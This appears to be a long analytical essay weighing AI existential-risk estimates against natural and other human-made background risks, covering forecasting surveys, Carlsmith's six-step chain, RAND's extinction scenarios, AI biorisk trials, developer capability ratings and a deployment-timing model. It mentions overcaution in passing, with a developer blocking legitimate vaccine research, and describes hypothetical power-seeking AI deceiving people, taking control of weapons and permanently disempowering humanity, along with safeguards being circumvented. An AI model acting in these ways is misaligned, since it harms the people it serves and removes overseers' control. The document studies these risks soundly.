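The same error appeared in a later study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Experts and superforecasters expected language models to take until 2030 to reach certain capabilities that would raise the risk of an epidemic, but the models reached some of them within months of the survey. One of these capabilities was matching a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, which the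 median expert had said would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would raise their estimate of AI's risk, but not to the experts' level. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk at 1% and the experts put it at 6%. The remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do. With faster progress, any protection AI offers against other dangers would also come sooner and cover more of the century.

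The check can't show which group is right about extinction. The resolved questions covered about three years, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Participants' accuracy on them had a correlation close to zero with their level of concern about every long-term risk to 2100 that the institute examined. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence. Considering AI risk alone, the superforecasters put the chance of survival at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

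## Setting measured rates beside judged probabilities

Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave it 3%. These figures come from people reasoning about systems that nobody has yet built. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival imply, with modest confidence, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is at most about 0.115% a century. A decision about AI has to weigh figures like these against each other despite the difference in evidence.

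### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Beard, Rowe and Fox describe two ways to understand a probability in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, their review of ten methods for estimating existential risk. On the frequentist account, a probability describes how often something happens, and researchers estimate it from past cases. On the Bayesian account, it describes how strongly someone believes something will happen. That person starts with a prior belief and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. They also have to give reasons for the number so that others can challenge it.

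Super-eruptions have happened often enough for geologists to count them, but human extinction has never happened. A record without events can give only an upper limit on the rate, because it fits a rate of zero at least as well as a small positive one. A short record gives a very loose limit. Chatbots built on language models have been in wide use for about four years. Applying the arithmetic behind the 0.115% figure to four years without an AI catastrophe gives a limit of about 44% a year, and even that limit would apply only to the systems of those four years.

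Scarce evidence also makes Bayesian estimates less reliable. In most sciences, the estimates of people with different priors converge as data accumulate. Beard, Rowe and Fox point out that priors matter much more for existential risk, where there is little data to correct them. Two careful people can read the same research on AI and give risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Carlsmith's chain of judgements

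The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his reasoning in unusual detail in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He was considering AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters assessed the same steps.

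| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
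| Such systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5%, and in May 2022 he said his estimate had risen above 10%. No count of past events supports any of his six probabilities, and because the result is their product, modest changes to them compound. For example, raising the first from 65% to 80% and the third from 40% to 65% would double the original result.

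The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three. When they estimated the overall risk directly, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers. Some of the gap may arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. People may also find it hard to judge a step as if all the earlier ones had happened. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would clearly be struggling to control them, and the next step would be more likely than it seems today.

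How someone divides up the problem can also affect the answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's steps are about avoiding catastrophe, when people should be asking how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It suggests that this may lead readers to underestimate the risk. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who put the risk above 77%, had a similar concern. Suppose that an outcome depends on six conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. If disaster requires all six, its probability is 26%. If safety requires all six, the probability of disaster is 74%.

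Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, allowed for uncertainty about each step in a chain, arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%, and argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Someone making a single decision about AI needs the average probability, though Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose a chain has two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The product could be 0.01%, 0.5% (in two ways) or 25%. The median is 0.5%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is the average, about 6.5%.

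### The case against using AI estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numbers like these. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to be able to justify that probability, and they think nobody can do that for AI.

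Most risk estimates depend on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change that estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

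A well-tested theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how often much larger ones should occur. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy world agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

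A forecaster's good track record may not justify trusting their estimate of AI risk, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and even a very long record would hardly reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one forecast in a hundred would differ, and the difference would barely affect the scores. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

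Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or safety research. Both effects would make published estimates of AI risk too high.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended the tournament's reciprocal scoring but warned that the scores are imperfect substitutes for accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants may start from the published medians and adjust them only slightly, so estimates could converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

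Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. But the two groups were about equally accurate in the tournament's results to mid-2025, which don't support that preference.

### The case for comparing them anyway

These criticisms are good reasons to distrust an estimate of 3%, but they don't give us a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they let others check who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress.

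In a 2020 paper, Seth Baum replied to the review of methods, and he summarises that reply in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He argues that estimating a risk matters only when the number affects a decision. A measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But building superintelligent AI for protection would add one risk to reduce others, and Beard, Rowe and Fox say that trade-offs between risks require numbers. Someone who refuses to compare the risks still has to favour building AI or not building it, and either choice implies a view about which risk matters more.

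The figures for natural hazards also include a judgement about how often an event would be catastrophic. Given a 0.6% chance of a super-eruption each century, Ord's 0.01% for existential catastrophe implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would cause such a catastrophe, a proportion not found in any eruption record. The survival limit avoids this step but requires other choices, such as whether to start counting from our species or our genus, and whether to correct for observer selection. Depending on these choices, the limit ranges from 0.0115% to 0.19% a century, a factor of about 16. By comparison, reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates ranging from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%.

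Beard, Rowe and Fox informally rated each method. The table shows some of their ratings, with examples of each kind of estimate.

| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending past data with a simple model | Power laws for terrorism | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | False alarms of nuclear attack | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | Climate models | High | High | Very low |
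| One person's judgement | Ord's table | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Opinion surveys | The 2008 conference survey | Medium | Low | Medium |

A review of 66 sources rated simple extensions of past data below opinion surveys for rigour, so an estimate that starts from real counts isn't necessarily better. In one case, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

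Baum noticed that the easier methods tend to give poorer results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agreed there is a trade-off but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. In their original review, they recommended, especially for AI, more structured discussion in which experts explain their estimates and then revise them.

### Which risk is larger

The upper limit on risk from natural hazards is 0.115% a century, or about 0.09% over the 78 years the forecasts cover, from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about 4 times the 78-year limit, and the AI experts' 3% is about 33 times. Natural hazards could be the larger risk only if the AI estimate were below 0.09% by 2100, or 0.115% a century.

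A few published estimates are that low. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave AI 0.088% by 2100, just under the limit. Grilo's 1 in 100,000 a year comes to 0.1% over a century, also just under it. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's figures, gave the equivalent of 0.0005% a year, or 0.05% a century. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports a low estimate from Ben Garfinkel of 0.4% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which is still well above the limit.

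The true natural risk is probably below the limit, so an AI estimate just below the limit doesn't show that AI is the smaller risk. The extinction rate for a typical mammal or early human species is roughly 0.01% a century, and the superforecasters' estimates for natural causes add up to about 0.006% by 2100. Fodor's AI estimate is about five times the rate for a typical species, while Thorstad's is far below it.

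The ranges show how reliable the ranking is. The table gives each range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The figures for natural risk start from the assumption that every extinction rate is equally plausible, then take into account 200,000 years of human survival.

| Extinction risk | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, per century | 0.014% | 0.035% | 0.069% |
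| AI by 2100, superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI by 2100, AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

Even the lower end of the AI experts' range is more than three times the upper end of the natural range. The superforecasters' range overlaps with the natural range because at least a quarter of them put AI's risk close to zero. But the natural range describes one person's uncertainty, while the AI ranges describe disagreement among many people, each of whom may be very unsure of their own number. Anyone who wants to be nearly certain about natural risk has to use the looser limit of 0.71% a century, which is above the superforecasters' median for AI but below the experts'.

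To keep an overall estimate of AI risk below 0.115%, someone must be quite confident that the more worried forecasters are wrong. Giving the AI experts' median a 3.8% chance of being right is enough to reach 0.115%, even if the risk is otherwise zero. For Ord's estimate of 10%, a chance of about 1.2% is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these chances are also guesses.

The comparison also covers only extinction. For permanent collapse, the upper limit on natural risk is 2.3% a century, six times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, so the survival record can't show which risk is larger.

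### Applying the same standards to both sides

Most of the estimated background risk is based on judgements much like those about AI. Someone who rejects AI estimates because they have no reference class should also reject most estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. Removing these and the "other" human-made risks from Ord's table leaves a background risk of about 0.3%. AI could then do little to reduce existential risk, and the risk from AI itself would be unknown. Someone who accepts judged probabilities can keep Ord's background risk of 9%, but then has no principled reason to ignore his 10% for AI.

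People who want AI as protection against other existential risks have to justify both a high estimate of those risks and a low estimate of AI's own risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI because of a high estimate of its risk. By the same reasoning, anyone who would expose humanity to that risk because of a high estimate for pandemics should have to defend the pandemic estimate.

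The figures should also be based on similar efforts to prevent a catastrophe. The long-run asteroid rate applies if nobody deflects asteroids, whereas an AI estimate usually allows for safety work. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could define AI risk in the absence of safety work, since companies need their systems to do what customers want. Beard, Rowe and Fox generally assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they do now.

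Arguments about how hard it is to kill everyone need the same consistency. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND Corporation, led a team that tried to describe how AI could cause human extinction. He explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that they started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to.

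The team concluded that an AI that controlled all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI might come close to killing everyone with several pathogens, but it would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, an AI would have to arrange for several hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases to be produced in secret.

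Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, so he does not rule extinction out.

These obstacles lower the background risk as well as AI's. If an AI that fired every warhead to kill everyone would probably fail, a war between governments that want to survive is even less likely to cause extinction. Human attackers with a pathogen would also have to reach isolated communities, and would have fewer ways to do it than an AI would. Vermeer says none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which counts against much of the concern that false alarms or laboratory escapes could cause extinction.

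Suppose the background risk is 4%, AI would remove half of it, and AI's own risk is 3%. AI's risk is then above the break-even level of about 2%. If the obstacles make every kind of extinction ten times less likely, AI's risk falls to 0.3% and the break-even level to 0.2%, so AI's risk is still too high. If someone reduced AI's risk to 0.3% but left the background at 4%, AI's risk would be well below the break-even level, but only because they had applied the obstacles to AI's risk and not to the background.

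The obstacles could reduce the background risk by more than they reduce the risk from AI. An AI could keep pursuing survivors after a collapse, which a virus or a nuclear winter cannot do deliberately, and it might have methods that Vermeer's team did not examine.

The RAND team also left out permanent collapse and loss of control over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat these as separate outcomes, each needing its own evidence. They agree that a claim of extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt. But humanity could lose power permanently without any disaster, by gradually handing decisions to AI until people had no realistic way to take them back. Dispersed populations and isolated islands offer no protection against that. The paper gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

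### When 241 language models agree

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question about extinction or permanent loss of power. The models gave a median of 10.0%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

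The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and the results of expert surveys. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

A large sample adds much less information when the estimates share errors. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, averaging them is as informative as averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent estimates. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than ten even if it is only 0.1. Kauk didn't measure this correlation, but models trained on much of the same text could easily share more than half of their error.

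Some results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million units of input text to 13.2% for one costing $16. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimates hardly changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose. Kauk considers whether more capable models might have some information about their own abilities, but the study doesn't show that they do. Price is a rough measure of capability, and the more expensive models may also differ in their training text or safety training.

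Newer models' estimates were also closer to one another, though not higher. These models may share more training data, including published risk estimates, or their developers may use similar methods to shape their answers. The models gave estimates only for AI, so their 10% cannot be compared with model estimates for nuclear war or disease. Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answer after developers remove published estimates from the training data. If they still gave 10%, it would be harder to dismiss their agreement as repetition of estimates from Ord and the surveys.

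## How much of the background risk AI could remove or add

A high estimate of the background risk makes a strong case for AI only if AI would remove much of that risk. The break-even AI risk is roughly the background risk multiplied by f, the share that AI would remove. An AI that removed a tenth of a 9% background risk would justify an AI risk of up to about 1%.

f should include only what AI adds to the precautions that estimates like Ord's already allow for. AI could also make some of the other dangers worse, perhaps for years before it made any of them better. f is therefore a net figure, and it can be negative. If AI doubled a hazard for ten years and then halved it, another twenty years would pass before the reduction made up for the increase.

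### Asteroids and food without sunlight

There is very little risk from asteroids and comets left for AI to remove. On Ord's figures, perfect protection against them would justify an AI risk of one in a million. Astronomers have already found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. AI could search telescope images for the asteroids that surveys have missed and help plan a mission to deflect one, but someone would still have to build a spacecraft and fly it to the asteroid in time.

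Nobody has a practical way to stop a super-eruption, so AI would mainly help people survive the cold and darkness afterwards. Researchers could use it to develop hardier crops, or food that factories can make without sunlight. These foods would also help after a nuclear war. In the earlier example of a war between the United States and Russia, halving the chance that famine leaves no viable population would halve the risk of extinction. If AI also halved the chance of war, a quarter of the original risk would remain.

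Even with a way to make the food, someone would have to build the factories before the disaster, and governments would have to share the output. Governments could already store far more food than they do, so a better way to make food might change little.

### Crisis decisions and arms control

A false alarm is most dangerous when operators can't explain it in time. An AI that combined data from many sensors might identify a moonrise or a research rocket within seconds, which would give leaders more time to think. But they would have to trust it, and its developers could train and test it only on simulated attacks, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

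AI could also make arms-control treaties easier to verify by searching satellite images for hidden weapons. This would help governments that want a treaty but fear cheating, and do much less for those that don't want one. The United States and Russia had decades of experience checking each other's arsenals, but they still let New START expire without a replacement.

Better surveillance could raise the risk of war. If AI let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country could no longer count on being able to retaliate, and would have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

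Faster technological change could also leave leaders with less time to make decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is that people would still think and talk at the same pace, while weapons and events could change faster than people could understand them.

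### Vaccines, detection and clean energy

Engineered disease has the largest effect on f of any named hazard in Ord's table. AI could help to recognise an unknown pathogen in genetic data, choose promising drugs and design vaccines. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes progress of this kind, including a 2025 case in which a model produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells that pointed to a possible treatment. A hypothesis is a long way from a working treatment, and even further from one that could stop a pandemic.

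Much of the wait for a vaccine comes after the design is finished. Trials take months, and regulators work to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice. In an outbreak that doubles every five days, infections grow 64-fold in a month. Designing the vaccine faster wouldn't shorten that wait, but a government could change the notice rule without AI. Cleaner indoor air and routine sequencing also depend more on money and installation than on new discoveries.

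AI might also help with clean energy by finding cheaper batteries or better materials for solar panels, but renewable energy is already getting cheaper, and people would still have to replace power stations, factories and vehicles. Carbon dioxide already in the air would keep warming the planet unless people removed it, which takes a lot of energy and equipment.

Suppose AI overcame all these obstacles and removed every natural hazard in Ord's table, along with the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, but no other risks. Then f would be only 3.6% and the break-even AI risk about 0.35%. f can be high only if AI also reduces the risks from engineered pandemics and Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" risks. Nobody can describe a specific defence against an unforeseen danger, so a high f depends on AI being good at solving problems in general.

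### The exit-strategy argument

An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably did what its makers intended, might not need a separate solution for each hazard. It could notice new dangers before people did, find agreements that rival governments preferred to war, and stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon. Then f would be close to 100%, even for unforeseen risks. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many people who expect superintelligence believe that humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and use AI to solve its other problems.

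Some supporters of rapid AI development also argue that humanity needs a way to end the danger of nuclear war, which accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. At a constant 0.25% a year, the rate implied by the nuclear experts' median forecast, the chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people is 22% over a century and 92% over a thousand years. Trade and democracy once seemed to be reducing the danger, but relations between the nuclear powers have since worsened. These supporters think a superintelligence without national loyalties might end it. They conclude that anyone who wants to ban AI should propose another solution, and that faster development is the cautious choice until there is one.

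The arithmetic is correct for a constant hazard, but war need not be inevitable if the hazard keeps falling, even if it never reaches zero. If the 0.25% fell by a fiftieth each year, the chance of such a war over all future time would be about 12%. A long series of modest improvements could therefore be an exit too, though supporters of the argument can fairly doubt that governments would keep making them.

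The argument also depends on nuclear war being an existential risk, and most nuclear wars probably wouldn't end humanity. In the worked example, the risk of extinction from a US–Russia war was 0.022% a century. The accumulated risk would take about 23,000 years to reach 5% at that rate, and 2,300 years at ten times that rate. A ten-year delay to AI would therefore add an extinction risk of between 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 4,500. It would also add about a 2.5% chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people. That is a strong reason to reduce nuclear risk, but someone who counts such a war should also count AI disasters of the same size.

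The value of f also depends on how much power the AI has. Leaders could ignore an AI that only gave advice. To stop them from launching missiles, it would need control over weapons or some other way to force governments to comply. A misaligned AI, or a small group that controlled the AI, could use the same power to take over permanently. Giving AI enough power to bring f close to 100% would therefore tend to raise AI's own risk. It would be inconsistent to estimate f for an AI that can overrule governments and AI's own risk for one that can't.

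The period before such a system arrived could also be dangerous. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals might attack while they still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power afterwards, will work only if people adopt them early.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

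Engineered disease is also the hazard with the most evidence that AI could add to the risk. The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They forecast that AI able to match leading virologists would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025.

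The experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the annual risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with strong safeguards, so the safeguards would prevent about nine-tenths of the increase. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these included protections against users who try to trick a model into helping, and a legal duty for companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Developers would also have to keep their most capable models private. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, so the 0.4% figure is a poor guide to the risk if such models are freely available.

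An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from causing extinction. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean 1.2 more such epidemics a century on average. If 1 in 10,000 of these led to existential catastrophe, the proportion Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for pandemics, the extra risk would be 0.012%. If AI instead multiplied Ord's 3.3% estimate by five, the risk would reach about 17%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because AI might help many people make ordinary pathogens without helping anyone make one that could end humanity.

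### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without human guidance, and the models' safety filters were off.

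Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that language models made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

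So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025 and excluded experienced scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. On the other hand, the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed. An attacker without these would find the same work harder. The result is good evidence that those models didn't greatly help beginners, but much weaker evidence about later models or expert users.

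Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their forecast would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

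These answers cast doubt on the 1.5% from the earlier study. The forecasters gave their 0.3% after AI had matched the virologists, and their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Different people answered the two surveys, but the gap suggests that the earlier experts may have inferred too much from a test score.

### What developers report about newer models

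OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025, it gave GPT-5 this rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It also treated GPT-5.6 as High in 2026. In November, it went further and determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did meet the threshold, according to the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, found Astra highly capable but saw no distinct step change from earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

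The rating describes what a model can do, and safeguards limit how much of that ability users can access. Safeguards don't necessarily improve with each release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests both new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and that OpenAI then adjusted what they refuse.

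Anthropic, another developer, separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. Help with new weapons matters more for extinction, because humanity has survived every known disease. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought Sonnet 5, which is less capable in some areas, would give unskilled attackers only limited help, and was unsure how much it might speed up skilled ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for new weapons, so later ratings may not be directly comparable.

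These ratings are developers' assessments of their own products, and none gives the probability of an attack. But they do suggest that the 2026 trial is a poor guide to how much current models can help skilled people.

Blocking dangerous requests can also reduce the protection AI offers. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, says the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic sometimes couldn't tell which of the two a scientist was working on and blocked the work anyway, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Developers try to reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers wider access.

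### New weapons from faster research

AI could also speed up the invention of new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect new dangers from bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and technologies that nobody has anticipated.

They worry that fast progress would speed up some things much more than others. Research that relies on calculation or simulation, such as computational biology, would accelerate most, while drug development would still need slow experiments. People might therefore learn to design a dangerous pathogen long before they could show that a vaccine against it was safe. An attacker would also need laboratory work, but wouldn't have to wait for a regulator. Fast progress would bring benefits sooner too, so they don't argue that it would be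 worse overall than slow progress.

Faster research could also bring next century's dangers into this one. Ord's 3.3% estimate for unforeseen human-made causes covers a hundred years of invention. If AI added another hundred years' worth of invention to the same period, people would face more of these dangers before 2120, although they might also have better defences. Someone who expects AI to remove most unforeseen risk has to show that the defences would be ready before the dangers appeared.

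### A net removable share

Suppose AI halves the risk from engineered pandemics through earlier detection and faster vaccines, but doubles the risk from nuclear war by shortening crises and making submarines easier to find. The figures below are illustrative.

| Hazard | Risk without AI | Effect of AI | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | Halved | 1.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | Doubled | 2% |
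| Everything else | 1% | No change | 1% |
| Total | 5% | | 4.5% |

AI removes 1.5 points and adds 1, so the net removable share, f, is 0.5 of the 5 points, or 10%. The break-even AI risk is about 0.5%. Counting only the benefit would put f at 30% and the break-even risk at about 1.6%, which is about three times too high.

If an estimate of AI's own risk already includes wars that AI made more likely, f should leave them out.

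The result also depends on which hazard AI makes worse. If AI halved the risk from nuclear war and doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, the total risk would rise from 5% to 7.5% and f would be −50%. In that case, even an AI that its makers could control perfectly would put humanity in more danger than having no AI.

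## Models of when risky AI lowers total risk

The break-even formula compares building AI with never building it, but people can also build it later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers remain in the meantime. In published models of this trade-off, the acceptable AI risk ranges from well under 1% to 97%. The models differ mainly in what counts as a loss and whether waiting is an option.

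### The waiting model

Suppose a background catastrophe has a constant chance r of happening each year. AI deployed today would cause a catastrophe with probability a₀, and safety research lowers that probability at a rate of k per year. Deployment either permanently removes every other danger or ends humanity, and the aim is to maximise the chance of the first outcome.

If people deploy AI after t years, they have to survive first the wait and then the deployment. The chance of surviving both is

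e^(−rt) × (1 − a₀e^(−kt))

To find the best moment, suppose AI's risk has fallen to a, and consider waiting one more year. Research lowers the risk by about ka. Meanwhile, a background catastrophe happens with probability r. It costs humanity its future only in the cases where AI would have worked, a share of 1 − a, so the cost of waiting is r(1 − a). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

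a = r / (k + r)

Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives the same answer. If k is 10% and r is 0.1%, people should deploy AI once its risk has fallen to about 1%. The table shows what happens at these rates if AI's risk starts at 50%.

| Years of waiting | AI's risk at deployment | Background risk during the wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 8.6% |
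| 39 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

This standard is much stricter than the break-even formula. A background hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century, so if AI would remove all of it, a 5% risk from AI is below the break-even point. In the waiting model, another year of research would cut that 5% by about half a percentage point, while adding about a tenth of a point of background risk. Building AI now would therefore lower total risk, but building it a few years later would lower total risk further.

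The acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of r to k. If safety research lowered AI's risk by 1% a year instead of 10%, the acceptable risk would rise from 1% to about 9%, because waiting would reduce AI's risk more slowly. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and safety research is slow may therefore have less reason to wait than someone who thinks the research is fast.

The best time to deploy AI also depends on whose survival counts. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept an AI risk of about 9%, even if the chance of human extinction were only 0.1% a year. A new safety technique that cut AI's risk from 15% to 8% could then backfire, because the government would deploy at once when it might otherwise have agreed with its rivals to wait until the risk was near 1%.

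### Constant and falling background risk

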